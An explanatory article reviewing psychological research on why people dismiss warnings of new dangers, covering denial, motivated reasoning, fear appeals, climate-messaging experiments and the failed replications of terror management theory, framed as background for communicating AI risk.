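# Why people dismiss warnings of new dangers, and what this means for communicating AI risk

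## What a defence against a warning is, and how it differs from reasoned doubt

People who warn of a danthat nobody has yet experienced often meet disbelief or indifference. Psychologists and sociologists have studied these reactions mainly in response to warnings about climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. The reactions are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because some researchers warn that it poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

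Someone who dismisses a warning of a new danger may have rejected or avoided it because accepting it would be unpleasant or require sacrifices. This is a defence, or defensive dismissal. Or they may have considered the evidence and found it weak, which is reasoned doubt. An onlooker usually cannot tell which has happened. A communicator who mistakes a good objection for a symptom of fear will offer reassurance instead of an answer, while one who makes the opposite mistake will pile up evidence that nobody reads.

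### From warning to action

Disaster researchers have studied most closely how people respond to warnings, in floods, hurricanes and other emergencies. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) summarises decades of their work. Roughly, a person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them, and decide what to do. They can stop at any of these steps, and a defence may or may not be the reason.

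| Step | Dropping out without a defence | Dropping out through a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The siren is out of earshot | The listener switches off the radio when the forecast begins |
| Understanding | "Flood" has only ever meant ankle-deep water here | The listener settles on the mildest reading because any other would mean leaving |
| Believing | The same forecaster has a poor record | The listener picks holes in a forecast they would accept for the next town |
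| Applying it to oneself | The house stands on a hill | The listener assumes, without checking, that the water will stop short |
| Deciding | A child is still at school | The listener declares that nothing can be done, with a full tank and an open road |

Hesitation is also normal. Before they act, people ring relatives and look at what the neighbours are doing, which researchers call milling. According to the National Academies, it occurs whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it. Milling can look like disbelief, although most people come to believe a warning this way. Cues in the surroundings also help, as when heavy rain makes a flood warning easier to accept. A danger that has never occurred offers few such cues, and the neighbours know no more about it than anyone else, so belief presumably depends more on whether people trust whoever gives the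 warning.

### Three forms of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the related problem of how people respond to knowledge of atrocities and suffering. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) sorted denials by what the speaker denies.

Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen or is not true, such as the claim that the planet is not warming. In interpretive denial, the speaker accepts the raw facts but gives them another meaning, as when a person accepts the hospital figures in a pandemic but calls the disease a bad flu. In implicatory denial, the speaker accepts both the facts and their usual meaning, but denies or plays down their psychological, political or moral implications. For example, a person may agree that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, add that it is no concern of theirs, and change the subject. A survey that measures only whether people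 think a danger is real will miss implicatory denial.

Cohen's three forms of denial describe the content of a dismissal, not its cause, so a dismissal that fits one of them may not be a defence. Some denials are correct. A government that denies a massacre may be telling the truth, and a bystander who says nothing can be done may be right. Other denials are deliberate lies. Cohen was most interested in the cases in between, where people seem to know and not know at the same time. He argued that, strictly speaking, the word "denial" fits only a person who at some level knows the thing they disclaim. By that standard, someone who has honestly concluded that a danger is unreal is not "in denial", even if they are mistaken.

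### Motivated reasoning

The best-known proposed cause of defences against warnings is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. Most later researchers start from the account in Kunda (1990), *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. A person may want to be right, whatever the answer is (an accuracy goal), or may want one particular answer (a directional goal). Kunda proposed that a directional goal works mostly through memory. Someone who wants a warning to be false searches their memory for facts and rules of thumb that count against it, and finds some. The search feels fair to them because they don't notice which memories they never looked for.

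To believe what they like, people need a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer. When they cannot put one together, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Popular retellings tend to omit this limit.

In Kunda's 1987 experiment, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such gap, and neither did women when the article described the health risks as less than serious. In a later study, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed description of research linking caffeine to a disease. Readers with a personal reason to dislike the result rated the methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still told the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones.

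Motivated reasoning does not cover every defence. A coffee drinker who sees the headline and turns the page has defended against the warning without reasoning about the evidence. Kunda deliberately set aside studies of how people choose which information to look at.

### Why disbelief alone proves little

Kunda included men to address a problem in interpreting an older finding, from 1965, that the US Surgeon General's report on smoking persuaded smokers less than non-smokers. The smokers may have been defending themselves against the warning, but they may also have thought smoking fairly safe before they read the report. People who start with different beliefs can reasonably end up with different beliefs after reading the same thing. Men presumably hold much the same views about caffeine as women do, so the contrast between the sexes makes prior belief a less likely explanation of Kunda's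 result. It doesn't rule out that explanation, since the women chose their own coffee habits. Kunda conceded that studies of this type, taken as a group, remain open to the objection, but noted that the few researchers who tried to exclude prior beliefs got similar results.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, raised the same objection to research on climate attitudes. Suppose two people each read a scientific report on global warming and a news article dismissing it as a hoax, and both finish as sceptics. One wanted to stay a sceptic and judged the texts accordingly. The other wanted the truth but trusts the newspaper much more than scientists. This second reader reached a false conclusion through the ordinary practice of giving less weight to a less trusted source. A researcher who looks only at their final opinions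 cannot tell the two readers apart.

One reader may dismiss a warning because they don't want to believe it, while another doubts it because they don't find the evidence credible. Druckman and McGrath concluded that most of the evidence offered for motivated reasoning about climate change fits both readers equally well. The data could not distinguish the two, which does not mean that motivated reasoning is rare. The difference matters for persuasion because evidence of a kind the second reader trusts might change their mind, but the first will find fault with that too until something changes what they want to believe.

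Believing a warning doesn't show that someone has reasoned well about it. People express more belief in climate change on unusually warm days, which Druckman and McGrath cite as an example of people moving towards the scientific view on almost no evidence.

Giving people a task with a right answer helps to distinguish defence from reasoned doubt, but only partly. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, asked 556 and then 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to evaluate two invented studies, one in which stricter rules lowered carbon dioxide emissions and one in which they raised them. Participants tended to read the data in line with their existing attitude to such rules. Some also misread the figures regardless of their attitude, and people who were good with numbers did this less, so part of the error came from difficulty with the task. But the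 researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so some of the apparent bias could have been reasoned doubt. Someone with good grounds for thinking that the rules work has some reason to suspect a table that shows the opposite.

### A test for a defence

Researchers can tell a defence from reasoned doubt by changing people's motive to reject a warning and keeping everything else the same, including the evidence. If people's belief in the warning then changes, they are showing a defence, because the motive has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

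Researchers could test for a defence by giving two randomly chosen groups the same text about a danger, then telling one group that the solution is cheap and the other that it is a painful tax. The cost of a solution doesn't affect whether the danger exists. If the group told about the tax doubts the danger more, prior beliefs and general distrust can't explain the difference, because random assignment spreads both evenly across the groups.

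Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, applied this logic in five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants had to identify patterns, and they were less accurate on those that could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. A possible shock is not evidence about which pattern is on the screen, so it gave them no good reason to see a different one. The effect was larger when the patterns were more ambiguous, as one would expect from Kunda's limit, and it disappeared when there was money to be won. Recognising a pattern is very different from judging whether a technology might end civilisation. The experiments establish that the mechanism exists, but they provide little evidence about how much of the public's doubt on any real issue comes from it.

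The order in which people learn things can serve the same purpose. A person who weighs evidence consistently should end with the same belief whichever piece arrives first. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) based a test on this. They randomised which party's endorsement of a ballot proposal participants saw and when they learned of it. If the order changes the final belief, the earlier information may have changed what people wanted the later information to show.

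In practice, the condition "irrelevant to the truth" is hard to meet. Changing the messenger does not meet it, because some messengers are more reliable than others. Changing the proposed remedy can also fail, because a reader who sees a proposal for a new tax may guess that a campaigner wrote the text and trust all of it less. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that researchers largely agree that a valid test must manipulate the motive, but argues that earlier studies had not done so cleanly. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to tell motivated judgements from other biased ones among the field's open questions. Even a successful test shows only a difference between groups, so it cannot identify which doubters were defending themselves.

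### Reading the experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts or questions, so that any systematic difference in the answers comes from the wording and not from the people.

An effect size expresses how large that difference is. The most common one, Cohen's *d* (after the statistician Jacob Cohen, not the sociologist), is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ:

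$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When *d* is 0.2 and scores follow the usual bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average outscores a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. Faults in those studies affect the combined estimate, and if journals mostly publish positive results, the estimate will be too high. A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants to see whether the result is the same.

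### What people say and what they believe

All of this relies on people's answers, which can differ from what they believe. Some respondents overstate their doubt. Druckman and McGrath describe people who treat a factual question as a chance to show support for their party, whatever they privately think. Others hide their doubt because it has become embarrassing, so surveys count them as believers.

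*Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2021) used a list experiment to estimate how much climate scepticism goes unrecorded. The survey, run in February 2018, covered 3,620 people in Germany and 3,640 in the United States. Everyone first answered a direct question about the causes of climate change. Later, about half of them saw four political statements, for instance that banning assault weapons would reduce the murder rate. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, that humans do not cause climate change. Both groups reported only how many statements they believed, so nobody had to reveal which ones. If, for example, the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20% of people must have believed the fifth statement.

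| | Deny human-caused climate change when asked directly | Gap between list estimate and direct answer | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | 7.7 points | 0.1 to 15.4 |
| Germany | 4% | 9.3 points | 1.9 to 16.4 |

Taken at face value, the list method finds about 50% more sceptics than the direct question in the United States and about three times as many in Germany. But these figures need caution, because the intervals are wide and the American one only just excludes zero. The full samples also failed a check on the method. Everyone who had openly denied human-caused climate change should have counted the fifth statement, but the totals implied that not all of them had. The wording also differed, so a respondent who thinks humans play a minor part would count as a believer on the direct question but might still agree with the statement on the list.

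Some subgroups did pass the check, including the richest fifth of Americans. In that group, 12% openly denied human-caused climate change, while the list estimate put the share at around 40%. Failures are harder to detect in smaller groups, though, so passing the check is less reassuring than it sounds.

Hidden doubt of this kind also makes the test for a defence harder to interpret. When an expensive remedy lowers the belief that people report, some of them may have doubted the danger all along, and the remedy may only have made them more willing to say so.

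## When fear leads to action and when it leads to avoidance

A fear appeal, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, is a message that describes a danger to persuade people to act against it. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over whether fear appeals work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American non-profit, considers them ineffective (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021, *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*).

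Critics worry that frightened people will defend themselves against the message instead of against the danger. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three such reactions, which *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises. Some people stop paying attention, some become hostile to the communicator and reject the arguments, and others forget the message, lose interest in the subject or play down the threat. Later theorists tried to predict who would react like this and who would take the advice.

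### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the most influential of these theories, the extended parallel process model, in 1992. In this model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements in turn.

People first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the harm seems trivial or unlikely, they stop thinking about it. If it seems both serious and likely, they become afraid, and the fear leads them to consider what they can do.

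They then judge efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can take it. Someone who trusts a vaccine but cannot get to a clinic has high response efficacy and low self-efficacy.

How people respond depends on the balance between the two judgements. People who feel able to deal with the threat think about how to protect themselves, which Witte called danger control. People who feel unable to deal with it try to get rid of their fear, which is fear control. Making a danger sound worse without saying more about how to deal with it may therefore push some listeners from danger control into fear control.

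Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading and a town's health office sends residents a leaflet recommending masks. The table shows the model's predictions for four versions of the leaflet.

| | High efficacy: masks block most of the virus, and the library gives them away | Low efficacy: masks hardly help, and the shops have run out |
|---|---|---|
| **High threat:** one in fifty infected people dies, and the virus is in your town | Danger control: the resident collects some masks and wears one on the bus | Fear control: the resident bins the leaflet and tells friends that the death rate is made up |
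| **Low threat:** most people get a mild cold, and the nearest case is abroad | Little reaction: the resident accepts that masks work but sees no need for one | Little reaction: the resident forgets the leaflet |

Only the resident in the top right-hand cell is reacting defensively. The two in the bottom row stay unprotected, but their conclusion is reasonable given what they read.

Fear control can also pass the test for a defence. A shortage of masks gives people a motive to reject a warning about a virus, but it has no bearing on how deadly the virus is. If residents who learn of the shortage doubt the death rate more than other residents do, they are probably reacting defensively. Declining to wear a mask need not be defensive, because someone who has read that masks hardly help has a good reason not to wear one. Most experiments on fear appeals measured whether people took the advice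 or approved of it, so a weak response to a low-efficacy message may be reasonable rather than defensive.

### Avoidance, belittling and reactance

Fear control can involve avoiding information. A frightened resident might stop reading the local newspaper or leave the room when the news comes on. Researchers find this hard to study, presumably because people who avoid a subject also avoid surveys about it. Moussaoui and colleagues left information avoidance out of their online questionnaire because it was too difficult to measure, though they asked whether people had wanted to put the threat out of their minds.

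Other people belittle the message, which the same questionnaire divided into reappraisal and denial. In reappraisal, people accept the warning but find reasons not to worry, for example that doctors will find a cure or that they know people with unhealthy habits who lived long lives. In denial, they reject the information itself, for example by agreeing that it was exaggerated, although someone with reasoned doubts would agree with that item too.

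Moussaoui and colleagues used these measures in an experiment with 230 adults, mostly in Mexico, who took an online Red Cross and Red Crescent course about heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses. One group saw only videos about the dangers of unhealthy habits. The other two groups also got advice on changing those habits, either before or after the videos. According to Witte's account, the group without advice should have been more defensive and less willing to change. The researchers found no significant difference between the three versions, though with so few participants they could expect to detect only medium-sized or larger effects. Across all three groups, people who tried not to think about the threat had weaker intentions to change, but reappraisal and denial were not linked to weaker intentions.

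Reactance is resistance to a message because it seems to restrict one's freedom. For example, someone who had planned to stay home might go out after hearing that the government has ordered everyone to stay in. Researchers often list reactance as a form of fear control, but it doesn't require much fear, since an order about something harmless can also provoke it. Reassuring people about the remedy might not help if they resent the remedy itself.

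Reactance doesn't necessarily stop people from acting. In a four-country study of cigarette warning labels, which Moussaoui and colleagues cite, smokers who reacted more strongly against the labels were slightly more likely to try to quit. The smokers most annoyed by the labels may have been those who were already uneasy about smoking.

The COVID-19 pandemic seems an ideal setting for observing reactance, because governments combined frightening news with unusually strict orders. The review *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* reports one study in which people who scored high on emotionality, a personality trait that includes a tendency to be fearful, were more accepting of the restrictions. This is some evidence against the idea that frightened people rebel, but the study compared people of different temperaments, and a message that frightens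 a calm person may have a different effect.

### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers have pooled the experiments on fear appeals several times and have reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) supported Witte's model. Strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. They produced the most behaviour change when the message also conveyed high efficacy, and the most defensive responses when it conveyed low efficacy. One weakness is that Witte and Allen tested the combination of threat and efficacy with a conventional analysis of variance rather than one adapted to meta-analysis.

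In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) argued that flawed methods had caused much of the disagreement. Only six studies met their much stricter standard. In those six, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). The researchers advised communicators not to use threats unless a pilot study shows that their material raises efficacy.

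Two years later, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) presented the largest analysis, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, a little above the conventional mark for a small effect. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of those that did not (0.43 against 0.21), but both kinds worked. The researchers concluded that fear appeals are effective and that no one had identified circumstances in which they backfire. They also tested predictions from terror management theory, which concerns reminders of death, and found no support for them.

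*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. It separated the effect of telling people that a recommended action works from the effect of telling them that they are able to take it, which earlier analyses had mostly lumped together. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they said that the action works and 0.18 when they said nothing about whether it works. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

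This last result would not fit Witte's model, in which people need both kinds of belief, but the evidence for the result is limited. Only one of the 84 manuscripts in the analysis, an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, varied self-efficacy information separately from response-efficacy information. The statements about self-efficacy may also have been too weak to change what people believed they could do. Most of the recommended actions were things like using a condom or having a check-up. People's confidence that they can manage an action might matter more when the action is difficult.

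### Why the meta-analyses disagree

The analyses differ in what they counted as an adequate study and in what they measured.

| | Experiments included | Outcomes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Only those that varied threat and efficacy independently, in every combination | Behaviour | 6 studies |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one or none | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | 248 samples |
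| Bigsby and Albarracín | As above, if the researchers described the efficacy content of the message | Intentions and behaviour, averaged | 158 comparisons |

The choice of outcome matters because a message can change what people approve of more easily than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions towards vaccination. Only one of those articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in uptake between tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal. But Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed behaviour separately and reported results consistent with their overall average, so the choice of outcome can explain only part of the disagreement.

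The inclusion rules matter because Witte's central claim is about an interaction, meaning that the effect of threat depends on the level of efficacy. To test it, a researcher needs all four cells of the mask example. Write $\bar{x}_{HL}$ for the average outcome with high threat and low efficacy, and so on, with threat always first:

$$\text{interaction} = (\bar{x}_{HH} - \bar{x}_{LH}) - (\bar{x}_{HL} - \bar{x}_{LL})$$

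Measuring the interaction between threat and efficacy requires comparing the effect of extra threat when efficacy is high with its effect when efficacy is low. A study that compares one frightening leaflet with no leaflet measures neither effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues included many such studies, which makes their average more precise but less informative about the interaction. They compared studies that had efficacy statements with studies that lacked them, and the two groups may also have differed in topic, audience or quality.

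Comparisons within a single study avoid that problem. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons in which people read equally frightening messages with different efficacy information. Positive efficacy information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues reported for high-threat messages and far more than the gap of about 0.2 between different studies. However, in some of the 19 comparisons, the other message cast doubt on the action instead of leaving efficacy out.

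That detail points to the biggest gap in the evidence, which is that it mostly lacks people who are frightened and believe that nothing will help (the top right-hand cell of the mask example). Leaving efficacy out of a message is different from conveying low efficacy. Readers who are told nothing about a remedy fall back on what they already believe, and most people already believe that they can brush their teeth or wear a seat belt. The 154 samples without efficacy statements in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore probably include many people who felt capable of following the advice.

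Few researchers have created that condition on purpose, probably because they think it unethical to lower people's confidence in their ability to protect their health. One team that did so wanted people with bulimia to seek help. It told some of them that admitting the problem to a stranger would be easy, and others that it would probably be hard. In 17 of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín collected, the fear appeal cast doubt on whether the recommended action would work, and in 10 it cast doubt on the person's ability to take it. Fear appeals of the first type still had a positive average effect (0.23). The average for the second type was 0.09, too close to zero to tell whether there was any effect.

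Individual results in the data of Tannenbaum and colleagues vary. In the bulimia experiment, the frightening message had an effect of 1.40 with high efficacy and −0.60 with low efficacy. The negative figure may mean the message backfired, but it could easily be chance, because each figure is based on 22 people. Wong and Cappella tested antismoking messages on much larger groups, of about 277 people each, and found an effect of 0.81 with high efficacy and almost exactly zero with low efficacy. Wurtele and Maddux found the opposite pattern, with their frightening message about lack of exercise working best, at 1.42, when it included nothing about efficacy.

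The analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Frightening messages usually help a little, and they help more when people learn that the recommended action works. Even in their strict analysis, Peters and colleagues found that threat had no effect when efficacy was low, not that it did harm. The claim that fear appeals never backfire is safe for ordinary health advice, but researchers have hardly tested it in the one situation where Witte would expect them to backfire, when the threat is high and people doubt they can do anything effective about it.

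The averages also do not support making a message as frightening as possible. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that compared at least three levels of fear, and the most frightening version did no better than the middle one (−0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). Bigsby and Albarracín describe some later studies that tracked changes in fear within the same person instead of comparing different people. In those studies, the relationship between fear and persuasion was curved rather than a steady rise.

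These findings come mostly from health campaigns, and they may not carry over to dangers that no individual can avert. Of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled, 80% concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for the 11 about the environment. One plausible reason for the gap is that people who fear cancer can go for a scan, but can do very little alone about climate change. The environmental studies may also differ in other ways.

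### When a defence helps to persuade

In Witte's model, a frightening message has failed if people respond to it defensively. *The impact of vulnerability to and severity of a health risk* (De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit, 2007) argues instead for a stage model, in which defensive thinking can make such a message more persuasive.

A person who feels vulnerable to a serious danger wants to believe that they are safe, so they first look for faults in the warning. If they find none, they can only feel safe by believing that the recommended action works. They therefore judge it generously and notice mainly the arguments in its favour. In the mask example, the resident starts by disputing the death rate, finds nothing wrong with it, and then becomes enthusiastic about masks.

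This fits Kunda's limit on motivated reasoning, since a good warning leaves people without a convincing case for dismissing the danger. Their motivated reasoning then makes them more inclined to accept the advice. It may make them just as inclined to accept bad advice, since frightened people also want to believe in a useless cure.

In Witte's model, a communicator has to convince frightened people that the remedy works. In the stage model, fear itself helps convince them, so a frightening message should have some effect even without arguments that the remedy works. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements, which fits the stage model better than it fits the strong claim that such messages fail. The interaction that Peters and colleagues found fits Witte's model better.

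The stage model also predicts that emphasising how severe a danger is should change attitudes, while emphasising that the listener is personally vulnerable should change intentions and behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found partial support for this. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes but also improved intentions, contrary to the prediction. Messages that stressed only vulnerability improved intentions and behaviour. Their effect on attitudes was unclear, because the interval ran from −0.51 to 1.47, which is too wide to show whether there was an effect.

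Few researchers have measured defensive thinking and persuasion in the same people, which would be a more direct test. In one experiment that did, by Blondé and Girandola, the more frightening message made people more inclined to think their own risk was lower than other people's. Moussaoui and colleagues report that this defensive reaction went together with a more negative view of the risky behaviour, as the stage model predicts. The smokers who resented the warning labels but still tried to quit are a similar case. An angry or dismissive response therefore does not necessarily mean that the message has failed.

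### Tests on climate change

This debate matters most for dangers that people have to act together to prevent and that do much of their harm in the future. Climate change is closer to these dangers than dental hygiene is. The largest test was *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to provoke negative emotions.

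The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also gave participants the tedious task of picking out certain numbers on up to eight web pages, and paid for a real tree for every page completed.

The doom-and-gloom message increased sharing the most, by 12.1% compared with the control group. It increased sharing even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But people who saw it planted fewer trees, and it reduced support for climate policies among those with low to moderate belief in climate change. If the researchers had measured only sharing, the message would have looked very successful.

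The interventions that reduced tree planting were also those that took the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they had set aside only so much time for the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but some negative effects remained. They also suggested that a message about an overwhelming problem makes planting a few trees seem futile, which in Witte's terms is low response efficacy. The study did not combine the frightening message with different levels of efficacy, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

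The drop in policy support looks more like a defensive reaction, since it occurred among people who were already doubtful. But these people may instead have found the message exaggerated and trusted it less. The researchers also had to estimate participants' prior beliefs, because they had not asked everyone about them.

One of the other interventions told people that collective action can be effective. It increased policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, and it increased belief in climate change even among sceptics. Whether collective action works has no obvious bearing on whether the planet is warming, so some sceptics may have doubted the problem partly because they saw no way to solve it. But all the interventions had small effects on belief and policy support. The best one for belief raised it by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best one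 for policy support, writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future, raised it by 2.6.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, used letters written from the future rather than to it. American parents read about two possible versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not. One group read a factual report, a second read AI-written letters in the voice of a person living in 2050, and a third read AI-written letters in the voice of their own child as an adult, using the child's real name and home town.

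Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy with people living in 2050, by about 0.6 points. Neither had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from their own child worked no better than letters from a stranger. Neither kind made parents more afraid, so the trial is better evidence that vivid storytelling has limits than that fear does.

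Parents who read either letter also rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the letters may have raised parents' concern while lowering their hope, and the two effects may have cancelled out. This loss of hope differs slightly from low response efficacy, because a parent might think the policies would work and still doubt that the public would ever accept them.

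Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the analysis covered only the 1,654 who had opened both futures. There were 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger's-letter group and 480 in the child's-letter group. If the three groups started out about equal, roughly four in five parents opened both versions of the report, but only about three in five opened both letters from their child. Some may have found the letters tedious or the avatar of their child silly. Others may not have wanted to hear from their son or daughter in a ruined world, which would be a kind of information avoidance that surveys usually miss.

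## Reminders of death and the dulling of feeling

In Witte's model, fear of gum disease and fear of nuclear war work the same way. Terror management theory gives death a special role, holding that people defend the beliefs they live by after thinking about death. Research on psychic numbing instead examines how a very large number of deaths may leave people feeling almost nothing. Writers often use both ideas to explain why the public ignores the worst dangers.

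### Terror management theory

The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. Humans want to survive, as other animals do, but they also know that they will die. According to *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pyszczynski, Lockett and colleagues, 2021), people manage the resulting terror with close relationships, self-esteem and a cultural worldview, meaning shared beliefs about what the world is like and how a good person lives. A worldview may promise literal immortality, such as life in heaven, or symbolic immortality, through a family or nation that outlasts the individual.

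If a worldview protects people from the fear of death, they should defend it more strongly just after being reminded of their own death, a state called mortality salience. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them as they die. Others answer the same questions about something else, such as dental pain. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task. After that, American participants might rate an essay, supposedly by an immigrant, that criticises the United States. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will rate it more harshly, a response researchers call worldview defence.

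Researchers include the unrelated task because the theory predicts different responses at different times. While people are consciously thinking about death, they use proximal defences, which deal with the danger itself. They push the thought away, decide that they are not at risk, or resolve to live more healthily. Once their attention has moved on but death is still at the back of their mind, they turn to distal defences, such as patriotism, which have no logical connection with dying. In one experiment on sunbathing, people who had just been reminded of death intended to use more sun lotion, but after a delay they intended to use less, presumably because a tan is good for self-esteem.

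A warning that humanity might die out also reminds people of their own deaths. This suggests that, some minutes after hearing it, they will hold more firmly to their existing beliefs, including any that conflict with the warning. Pyszczynski and colleagues explained reactions to COVID-19 in a similar way. They described comparisons of the virus to seasonal flu as a proximal defence, and argued that thoughts of death had probably widened the split between American liberals and conservatives.

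But they also classed following medical advice as a proximal defence, and cited surveys in which 92% of people had followed it to some extent. If wearing a mask and ridiculing masks both count as defences against death, the theory explains little about the pandemic unless it can predict who will do which.

### Many Labs 4 and the dispute over it

The evidence for the theory once looked strong. Treger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 277 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75.

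*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), the best-known attempt to replicate the effect, was originally designed to test whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help. The team needed a finding that would probably replicate but might require specialist know-how, and chose a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. Twenty-one American laboratories tested more than 2,200 people, who wrote about either their own death or watching television and then rated a pro-American and an anti-American writer. About half of the laboratories, chosen at random, followed a procedure developed with several of the original researchers. The rest designed their own version from the published article.

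Neither group of laboratories found the effect, so the team could not tell whether expert help matters. The overall estimate was *g* = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17 (*g* is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size).

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the team had broken its preregistered plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. They found a significant effect when they counted only the laboratories that met this requirement. The team ran the study between September 2016 and May 2017, and at least one of the original authors had said beforehand that they would not run it at that time. Donald Trump was elected during that period, which may have changed how Americans reacted to essays about their country.

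Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data using a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the results:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 means the data were five times as probable if death reminders have no effect as they were if the effect exists. A value below 1 means the data were more probable if the effect exists.

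| Whose choice of data | People | Laboratories | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 4 team | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.35 |
| Chatard and colleagues | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.16 |
| Chatard and colleagues, only people who identify strongly as American | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.79 |
| Hoogeveen and colleagues | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.33 |

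The critics' strictest selection barely favours the effect and excludes about nine-tenths of the participants. Hoogeveen and colleagues also tried all 45 distinct ways of selecting the data that the dispute had produced. In 43 of them the evidence went against the effect, and the other two favoured it with Bayes factors of only 1.5 and 1.7. A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the analyst expects, so they repeated the 45 analyses with four other sets of expectations. Only 12 of those 180 analyses favoured the effect.

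This is good evidence against a sizeable effect in that experiment. Other researchers have had little more success with similar experiments. Treger and colleagues ran five studies intended to build on the effect but could not reproduce it in any of them. In the first, people who had written about death rated the anti-American essay 3.55 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.56 for everyone else.

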